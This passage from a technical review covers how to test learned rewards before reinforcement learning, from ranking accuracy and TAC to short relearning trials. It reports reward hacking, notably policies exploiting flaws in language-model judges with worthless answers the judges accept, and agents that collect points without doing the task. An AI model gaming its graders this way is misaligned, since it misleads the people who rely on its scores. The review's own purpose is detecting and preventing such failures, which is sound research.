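Suppose the policy's own answers average 5 points, and the reward gives the preferred test answer 2 and the rejected one 3. The reward ranks the two incorrectly, but both score below the policy's average, so both have negative advantages and training generally makes both less likely. Harm-aware accuracy therefore doesn't count this as an error. If the rejected answer scored 6 instead, training would tend to make it more likely, and the error would count. This rule follows from Shang and colleagues' theory of which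 reward errors are benign, but it can still miss a harmful error when the preferred answer is the best one available.

This change can only raise a reward's measured accuracy, because it stops counting some errors and adds no new ones. In the two-step task with the room and the box, a learned score of 0.5 for staying outside can keep the robot from ever learning to fetch the box. But fetching the box still scores higher than either kind of failure, so plain and harm-aware accuracy are both 100 percent. A reward could even reach 100 percent harm-aware accuracy by scoring every test answer below the policy's average, in any order.

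| Measure | Needs the true reward? | Behaviour it scores | Depends on the starting policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | No, choices between answers are enough | Answers in a test set | No |
| Harm-aware accuracy | No, choices between answers are enough | The test set and new answers from the starting policy | Yes |
| TAC | No, a trusted ranking is enough | Whole episodes from selected policies | Only if that policy supplies episodes |
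| EPIC distance | Yes | Single steps from a fixed distribution | No |

### Thirteen rewards and four language models

To test whether these accuracy scores predict training, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each of the 52 combinations three times. They chose reward models with a wide range of scores on the public benchmark RewardBench2. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. This is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from expert data, because reward models of this kind normally learn from preferences.

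For each language model, they calculated the rank correlation between the 13 accuracy scores and the 13 gains in true reward. They also calculated regret, the share of the largest possible gain lost by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. If the best reward model would have raised the true reward by 0.10 and the chosen one raised it by 0.07, the regret is 30 percent.

Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more highly with the gains than plain accuracy did, and usually led to lower regret. The same pattern appeared with a different set of prompts, with a different model as the true reward, and when a GPT model judged the trained models' answers. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so neither measure is a dependable guide to choosing a reward.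 The evidence for preferring harm-aware accuracy is that the improvement recurred across settings.

Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test answers that the starting policy was likely to write. This didn't help consistently, so errors on unlikely answers were probably not the main reason for the weak correlations. The choice of test prompts mattered more, as accuracy on RewardBench2 predicted training much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training. Shang and colleagues suspect that no measure based only on rankings can predict training well, because rankings contain too little information about the true reward.

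### TAC scores and the policies that followed

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports TAC for five methods in three simulated environments, along with the true returns of the policies trained on the learned rewards. Two of the methods, R4 and RbRL, learn from simulated ratings, and the other three learn from simulated preferences. None of them used expert demonstrations, and the rewards kept changing as the policies trained. The returns are averages over the last 100 episodes of five runs, and the maximum is 1,000.

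| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: TAC | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30.3 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 4.9 |

In Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, TAC ranks the methods in the same order as return, so the rank correlation is 1. In Cheetah, where the robot has to run, TAC correctly puts RbRL last but reverses the order of the other four methods, so the correlation is 0. In Humanoid, where the robot has to stand up, the correlation is 0.7, but three of the five policies hardly learned anything, so their order means little.

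The Cheetah result may be because the methods faced tests of different difficulty. The test episodes came from training. If each method was tested on its own learner's episodes, PEBBLE's reward mostly had to rank slow runs. R4's learner got much further, so its reward also had to rank many fast runs, which may be harder to tell apart. If so, a reward can score well on TAC partly because its learner never reached the behaviour that would have exposed the reward's errors.

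### Robot rewards from demonstrations and from practice

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the case of expert data. It compares Robometer, a reward model that learns mainly from expert demonstrations, with the paper's own model, eVTA0, which learns from a robot policy's successes and failures. Robometer estimates how far a task has progressed. eVTA0 uses recent camera images to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed. At each step, eVTA0 is trained to predict its own estimate one step later, and at the end of the episode it is trained to predict the actual outcome.

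They scored both reward models in four ways on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Two of the tests used expert demonstrations. One measured how consistently the reward rose during a demonstration, and the other measured how consistently it fell when the demonstration was played backwards. The other two tests used the reward's final score for each of 400 attempts by a trained policy, about half of which failed. LIBERO-Long is the part of the benchmark with the longest tasks.

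| Test | Robometer, all LIBERO | eVTA0, all LIBERO | Robometer, LIBERO-Long | eVTA0, LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises during demonstrations | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Falls during reversed demonstrations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Separates successes from failures | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Squared error in final score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

These figures are for a version of Robometer that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 LIBERO demonstrations and 452 failed attempts. This version was almost perfect at following demonstrations, but eVTA0 evaluated a policy's own attempts more accurately. In one failed attempt, Robometer's scores stayed high after the robot had gone wrong, while eVTA0's estimate fell as the bowl became unstable and stayed low after it tipped over.

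Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve an existing robot policy, with 6,400 practice episodes for each reward. On LIBERO-Long, the success rate fell by 13.8 percentage points with Robometer and rose by 10.8 points with eVTA0. A researcher who had compared the two rewards only on expert demonstrations would have chosen Robometer.

The tests on the policy's attempts favoured the better reward, but only slightly. On LIBERO-Long, the rewards scored 0.90 and 0.93 for separating successes from failures, a gap that can hardly explain the 24.6-point difference between the trained policies. Both tests use only the reward's final score, while reinforcement learning also depends on its scores along the way. The policy results come from a single training seed. The version of Robometer also matters a great deal. Without fine-tuning, it scored −0.16 for separating successes from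 failures on LIBERO-Long, so a policy trained on that version would have had much worse guidance than the table suggests.

Which of two rewards looks better can also depend on the measure. Wu and colleagues trained another version of eVTA0 with the final outcome as the target at every moment. Its squared error was lower than the standard version's (0.04 versus 0.06), but its scores rose much less consistently during demonstrations (0.37 versus 0.84).

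### Does a good reward have to train a policy?

According to a footnote in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the field has no clear definition of reward evaluation. McKinney and colleagues argue that a learned reward should be able to train a new policy from scratch. This standard tests the reward on the job people usually want it for. A training run can expose spurious high scores, flat regions and local optima without anyone having to predict which of them will matter. Researchers also have to train policies to show that a measure that takes less compute predicts training, as Shang and colleagues did.

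Wang and colleagues object that this standard confuses reward quality with the success of the training algorithm. A good reward can look bad because the algorithm is unstable, has poor settings or gets an unlucky random start. They add that a bad reward can look good if the learner exploits its flaws to get a high return. But this second objection applies mainly to the learned return, and McKinney and colleagues judge new policies by the true return, which exploitation would normally lower.

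The first point is stronger, and the robot study illustrates it. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy on a binary reward that recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. If success is all that matters, this is the true reward, so no learned reward could be better aligned. Yet training on it lowered the success rate on LIBERO-Long by 1.4 points, while training on eVTA0's imperfect estimates raised it by 10.8. Judging rewards only by training results would therefore rank the true reward below an estimate of it.

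Wang and colleagues propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), a measure that needs neither the true reward nor any reinforcement learning on the candidate rewards. They start with pairs of episodes, one from an expert and one from a worse policy. From the expert's episodes, they estimate how valuable each action would be if the expert took over afterwards. They then clone the worse policy and improve the clone in steps, making the more valuable actions more likely each time. They prove that each exact step improves the true return, so the correct order of the resulting policies is known in advance. PPAC is the average rank correlation between this order and the order under the candidate reward.

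One test of PPAC used five rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. One was the true reward, and the others were altered versions of it or random numbers. Some of the altered versions added a bonus for keeping the body at a certain height, which is unrelated to running.

| Reward | TAC | PPAC | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
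| Small bonus for height | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large bonus for height | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Random | −1.00 | −0.93 | 1.89 |

Four of the five rewards received the same perfect TAC score, including one with a large bonus for the wrong goal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to TAC's reliance on pairs, but the choice of episodes probably mattered at least as much. The episodes came only from an expert and a half-trained policy, and even a poor reward can separate those. In the study of ratings and preferences, which used episodes from throughout training, TAC ranged from 0.02 to 0.88 on a similar running robot. STARC is supposed to ignore shaping, as EPIC does, but it rated the shaped reward worse than the one with a small bonus for height, so removing shaping can be unreliable in practice.

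PPAC separated the rewards well, but Wang and colleagues decided the correct order when they designed the rewards, not by training policies on them. The results therefore don't show that PPAC predicts training. PPAC also ignores shaping by design, so it can't detect a reward whose shaping slows a beginner down. Its guarantee weakens when there are too few episodes to estimate the expert's values accurately. Wang and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because the score covers only behaviour like that in the episodes provided.

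Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and say they aim to produce aligned rewards, not rewards that can train policies. They ask language models to suggest what a reward should measure, then set the weights from preferences between imagined episodes. They judge the result by TAC, partly because finding an optimal policy is intractable in their insulin task, where an episode has 5,760 steps. They also argue that TAC tests how a reward ranks all kinds of behaviour, while a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest.

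This aim is reasonable because a reward can be a statement of what people want, which they can use to compare finished policies or give to a better learning algorithm later. If today's algorithm can't learn from it, the problem may be the algorithm. Measuring alignment can also prevent a lot of wasted training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write a reward for pandemic rules from a realistic description of the goals, the reward had an average TAC of −0.37 for one of the two objectives they tested. It ordered only about 32 percent of pairs correctly, which is a good reason to reject it before training.

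A high TAC is less informative, because a policy can still learn slowly from a reward that ranks behaviour correctly. Someone who wants to train a policy therefore needs evidence from training as well as evidence of alignment.

Where the true reward is known, a control run that trains on it from the same starting point can address much of Wang and colleagues' objection. In the LIBERO-Long control, training on the binary reward lowered the success rate by 1.4 points. Training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8 points, so the algorithm's difficulty with the task probably explains only a small part of Robometer's failure.

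## Testing a learned reward on intermediate policies before training

A new learner has to pass through behaviour that clones rarely show. Before starting a full training run, a researcher can produce some of that behaviour and check how the learned reward scores it. The five tests below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The first four only require scoring episodes, and the fifth is a small training run.

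| Test | What it needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Score policies from novice to expert | Policies of graded quality and their true order | A better policy has a lower learned return |
| Check advantages at the starting policy | Episodes from that policy and their true outcomes | A helpful action has a negative advantage, or a harmful one a positive advantage |
| Measure reward variance at the starting policy | Several episodes from each starting state | The scores are nearly equal |
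| Score odd behaviour | Strange episodes, made by hand or found by search | A useless episode outscores a competent one |
| Run a short relearning trial | A small training budget and several random starts | Learned return rises and true return doesn't |

### Policies from novice to expert

Behavior-cloned policies cover only the upper end of the performance range, so the test also needs an untrained policy, clones that take random actions part of the time, and checkpoints from early in a reinforcement learning run. The researcher runs each policy for a few dozen episodes, lists the average learned returns from worst to best true performance, and looks for drops.

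In the two-step task with the room and the box, the learned reward ranked six policies correctly. The reversal appeared only with a seventh policy, $x = 0.25$, which had a learned return of 0.4375, compared with 0.50 for staying out. Any $x$ between 0 and 0.5 would show the same reversal.

Light noise would not expose the problem. An expert that gets each step wrong 10 to 40 percent of the time has an $x$ between 0.6 and 0.9, and the reward ranks such policies correctly. The noise has to be heavy enough that the policy usually fails. Looking at each drop separately also helps, because the overall rank correlation for the seven policies is still 0.90.

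Researchers have published tests on partly trained policies, including one on Atari games described below. The advice to search for reversals near the novice end is based on how local optima work, not on an established protocol. The search can miss reversals mainly because noise tends to weaken every skill at once, so the test policies lie along one route from novice to expert and the learner may take another.

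### Advantages at the starting policy

The second test concerns the first step of training. The researcher starts the initial policy in a chosen state, forces one action, lets the policy continue from there, and averages the learned and true returns separately over many episodes. Repeating this from the same state with a different action shows which action has the higher average return under each reward.

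Suppose the robot in the two-step task starts at $p = q = 0.2$. Entering leads to success 20 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.2 under both rewards. Staying out is worth 0.5 under the learned reward and 0 under the true one. Entering instead of staying out therefore changes the learned return by −0.3 and the true return by +0.2. Forcing the robot to enter 100 times would give an estimate of the success rate with a standard error of 0.04, precise enough to show that the signs differ.

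When forcing actions is impractical, whole episodes can serve instead. An episode's advantage is then its score minus the policy's average score. *PackFlow* (2026), which trains a model to generate molecular crystal structures, uses two measures to compare the advantages from two rewards. For $K$ samples with advantages $A^f_k$ under the learned reward and $A^r_k$ under the true one, they are

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign} A^f_k = \operatorname{sign} A^r_k\big], \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\sum_k A^f_k A^r_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k (A^f_k)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (A^r_k)^2}}$$

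For the robot at $p = q = 0.2$, the advantages are:

| Outcome | Probability | Learned advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 80% | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Enters and fails | 16% | −0.44 | −0.04 |
| Enters and finishes | 4% | +0.56 | +0.96 |

The cosine similarity is 0.53, but nearly all of it comes from the rare successes, and the signs agree in only 20 percent of episodes. The sign matters because, as Shang and colleagues showed, outputs that score below the starting average generally don't become more likely. Here the most common failure scores above that average.

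In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used the correlation between the two sets of advantages to choose among reward models for creative writing. A stronger language model served as the expert, and they compared 16 stories for each of 50 prompts. Training on reward models with a higher correlation at the start usually produced better writers. But even when the correlation was reasonable, the expert's scores could soon fall while the reward model's scores kept rising.

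Luo, Xu and colleagues developed a version of this test for robots that only requires a person to sort the starting policy's episodes by outcome. In one example from *CriticHack* (2026), a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet sometimes opens the upper drawer instead. The test flags the reward if these wrong-drawer episodes score higher, on average, than the episodes they could replace.

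The justification comes from the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$. That policy makes an episode $\tau$ more or less likely in proportion to $e^{f(\tau)/\beta}$. When the penalty is strong, the probability $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]$$

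The right-hand side is the outcome's average advantage. The reward model Robometer gave wrong-drawer episodes an average of 0.61 and all episodes an average of 0.32, so the test predicted that training would make wrong-drawer episodes more common. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6.

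An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this. Robometer scored 0.85 at separating successes from all failures, where guessing scores 0.5, but only 0.54 at separating successes from wrong-drawer episodes. The overall score was high because at least three quarters of the failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues applied the test in nine studies, and its predictions held in all nine, including seven made before training. One pass of the starting policy took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The test also confirmed a repair in which they moved the objects that the instruction didn't name back to their original positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and rescored them. The average score for the wrong drawer fell to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, and training then raised the wrong-drawer rate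 by only 1.9 points.

This kind of test works only if someone has thought of the bad outcome. It is also local, so it can raise false alarms. A robot that starts at $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$ faces the same −0.3 for entering but still learns to fetch the box.

### The spread of scores at the starting policy

The same episodes can also be used to calculate the reward variance without labels. The researcher runs the policy several times from each starting state, computes the variance of the learned scores for that state, and averages over states. A very low average suggests that training will be slow, based on what Razin and colleagues proved about reward variance.

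Kolekar, Genc and colleagues (2026), in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, use a related measure called headroom. They train language models to answer advertisers' questions with the help of software tools, and their reward combines rule-based checks with the opinions of other language models, so this isn't a reward learned from expert data. For each question $x$, the frozen starting policy produces eight attempts $y_1, \dots, y_8$, and the headroom is

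$$H = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{i} f(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} f(x, y_i)\right]$$

They combine it with teacher support, the share of a stronger model's demonstrations that pass a set of quality checks:

| | Headroom below 0.10 | Headroom of 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher support of 80% or more | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Teacher support below 80% | Improve the environment | Imitation, then more reinforcement learning |

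Kolekar and colleagues chose a route for each of 18 new features before reinforcement learning began, and 15 of them developed as predicted. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning on all seven skills gave an average gain of 1.62 points over a reference model. Skipping the skills that imitation had already taught well raised the average gain to 3.57 points and cut the computing time for reinforcement learning by 43 percent.

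Headroom measures how far apart the scores are, but not whether they are correct. In the two-step task at $p = q = 0.2$, the headroom is about 0.20, well above the threshold, but the learner still ends up outside the room.

The threshold doesn't transfer easily to other tasks either. For the novice robot that produces outcomes A, B and C equally often, the learned reward has a headroom of about 0.001, so the threshold correctly flags it. But the true reward, with a headroom of 0.096, would also fail the threshold. Headroom grows with the scale of the reward, so it makes sense to divide it by the gap between the expert's average score and the novice's.

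### Odd behaviour and the highest scores

Some behaviors that wrongly receive high scores are very different from anything the starting policy or a noisy clone does. To find them, a researcher can write a few deliberately useless policies, such as one that does nothing or one that holds the cup above the table, and compare their returns under the learned reward with those of competent policies.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) did this with rewards for Atari games. The rewards were learned from 12 imperfect demonstrations and a ranking of them, so the data is partly preferences. The paper's method, Bayesian REX, draws 200,000 candidate rewards from those that plausibly explain the ranking. Each policy then has a mean learned return across the candidates and a pessimistic one, which its return exceeds under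 95 percent of them.

For the shooting game Beam Rider, they scored four checkpoints of a policy that was learning from the true game score, plus a policy that never pressed a button:

| Policy | Game score | Steps per episode | Mean learned return | Pessimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Checkpoint B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| Checkpoint C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
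| Checkpoint D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The mean learned return ranks the four checkpoints in the correct order, but it ranks a useless policy that does nothing above all of them. Brown and colleagues tested this policy because they noticed that better checkpoints also played longer episodes. The do-nothing policy earns about a twelfth as much learned reward per step as checkpoint A, but its episodes last 73 times as long, so its total return is higher.

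They also recorded human players behaving oddly. In Beam Rider, one player flew into enemy bullets and another pretended to play while avoiding hitting anything. In the racing game Enduro, one stayed beside the last car and another rammed other cars. The learned reward ranked good play highest in both games, and it scored the player who pretended below one who tried but played badly. But odd behaviour is a useful test only if it varies the feature that the reward gets wrong. All the Beam Rider recordings lasted 1,000 steps, so they couldn't reveal a reward that favoured longer survival.

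The pessimistic score correctly penalised the do-nothing policy in Beam Rider, but it can also penalise good behaviour. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, a policy that averaged 401 points had a pessimistic return of −370.2, while one that never released the ball had a pessimistic return of 1.0. The best demonstration had reached only 32 points, so the candidate rewards gave widely different returns for such skilled play. Adding one ranked episode from each policy corrected both scores, raising the good policy's pessimistic return to 289.1 and lowering the other's to −13.5.

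A search can find odd behaviour that nobody thought of. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use a learned model of the environment to invent episodes, and choose those that maximise

$$\sum_t f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the model finds the episode and $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts. A user then labels the results, and any bad episode among them is a reward error caught before training. The method also looks for episodes that are novel, that score very low or that divide an ensemble of rewards. With simulated users in a navigation task, it produced an agent that never entered an unsafe state, while agents from the comparison methods failed 75 percent of the time. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) goes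 further and trains a separate policy to find flaws in a frozen reward model.

The highest-scoring episodes are worth inspecting even without a search, because their scores tend to be overestimates. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this for robot arms in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. A video model predicted what several short action sequences would look like, and a reward model scored the predicted videos. In 310 of 384 situations, the highest-scoring sequence was a new one rather than the existing one. When run in the simulator, 219 of these 310 sequences did worse than the ones they would have replaced.

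Kong and colleagues then trained an auditor to recognise scores that were far too high, using cases where they had both the predicted video and the actual result. Given one badly overestimated sequence and one other, it identified the overestimated one 77 percent of the time. The share of harmful replacements fell from 71 to 53 percent when they accepted a new sequence only if its predicted advantage was large and the auditor rated its risk as low. Policies trained on the selected sequences succeeded in 76.25 percent of trials, compared with 73.25 percent for policies trained on the original ones. These policies learned by behavioural cloning, so the result shows that auditing improves the choice of examples, but it doesn't test a reward in reinforcement learning.

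### A short relearning trial

The last test is a shortened version of McKinney and colleagues' relearning test. The researcher trains several new policies on the frozen reward, each from a different random start, for a fraction of the full budget and tracks both learned and true returns. Several starts are necessary because a single run can easily succeed by chance. If a reward fails from 30 percent of starts, one run will miss the problem 70 percent of the time, while five runs will all miss it about 17 percent of the time.

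Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give explicit rules for reading such trials. Their rewards are programs that a language model writes, not rewards learned from demonstrations. In small grid worlds where an agent must, for example, find a key and open a door, each reward first trains a policy for 500 episodes, and the full run takes 3,000. The rules are:

- If the average return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 percent, the agent may be collecting points without doing the task.
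- If the return is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 percent, the reward may be too weak to guide the agent.
- If the success rate has risen by less than 5 percent after more than 1,000 episodes, the agent may be stuck.

The first rule describes a case in which the reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The rule also raised false alarms. Success was not defined for two simulated running robots, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside high returns. This triggered the warning every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In a harder grid world called KeyCorridor, turning the rule off raised final success from 71 to 100 percent, though with only three runs per setting.

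Trial length matters too. In KeyCorridor, final success was 49 percent with 300-episode trials, 40 percent with 500 and 100 percent with 800, over three runs each. The third rule cannot apply in a 500-episode trial.

None of the rules' fixed thresholds would catch the failure in the two-step task. The learned return rises only from 0.44 to 0.50 while the success rate falls from 4 percent to zero, so neither of the first two rules applies. Plotting the learned return and the success rate together would make the problem obvious.

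A short trial can't reveal a failure that comes later. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example from language models. In one run, the policy's rating from a separate reference judge peaked at 802.8 at step 320 and fell to 501.5 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the reward model that trained it rose from 1,808.3 to 1,971.5. A trial that ended at step 320 would have missed the decline.

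### Labels when the true reward is unknown

All of these tests except the variance measurement need some evidence of which behaviour is better. Getting that evidence takes far less effort than writing a reward, because people can often recognise success without being able to express it as a formula, and the tests need labels for hundreds of episodes, not for every episode of a training run. Luo and colleagues point out that if no simulator can label the outcomes, a person can watch videos from one pass of the starting policy.

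Some labels take no effort to obtain. For example, a policy that does nothing fails any task that requires action. Adding more noise to a competent policy usually makes it worse, and Brown and colleagues describe earlier work that used this assumption to rank demonstrations automatically. The assumption may not hold for small differences in noise, so comparing widely spaced noise levels is safer.

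Other labels take a lot of work to produce. Kong and colleagues used 32,000 pairs of predicted videos and simulated results to train and evaluate their reward model and auditor. Another model could do the labelling, but if it learned from the same demonstrations as the reward, it may make the same mistakes. For example, if those demonstrations never show a robot holding a cup until time runs out, both models may count holding the cup as progress.

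### Why a learner can still fail after every test

A test covers only the behaviour that someone chose to score, and training may produce other behaviour, depending on the reward, the algorithm and chance. Even a complete check of the starting policy goes out of date, because advantages change as the policy changes.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows both the value and the limit of testing at the start. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. The judges sometimes accepted 14 known kinds of worthless answer, and the researchers first fine-tuned the policy to produce these occasionally. They then calculated the exposure of each kind, how often the policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. A kind that appears in 4 percent of answers and is accepted 60 percent of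 the time has an exposure of 2.4 percent, while one that appears in 1 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time has an exposure of only 0.9 percent.

In the 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a flaw, the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. Exposure is therefore useful for deciding which odd behaviour to fix first.

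But exposure at the start didn't predict which flaw the policy would exploit later. In three of four further runs, a second flaw overtook the first within 130 steps and had replaced it by step 300, although its initial exposure was below that of any flaw exploited in the main runs. Early in training, the judge rejected most answers, so any flaw that it accepted fairly often was better than average. Once most of the policy's answers exploited the first flaw, the average rose to that flaw's acceptance rate. Only a flaw that the judge accepted even more often could then have a positive advantage.

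A robot that learns to stand may likewise reach states where the reward has errors that no test at the start could have found. The practical response is to repeat the tests on the current policy during training. When Ye and Benton adjusted a reward model's grading instructions, they collected 100 new expert labels every 50 steps and stopped to revise the instructions when the expert's scores fell significantly. They checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.
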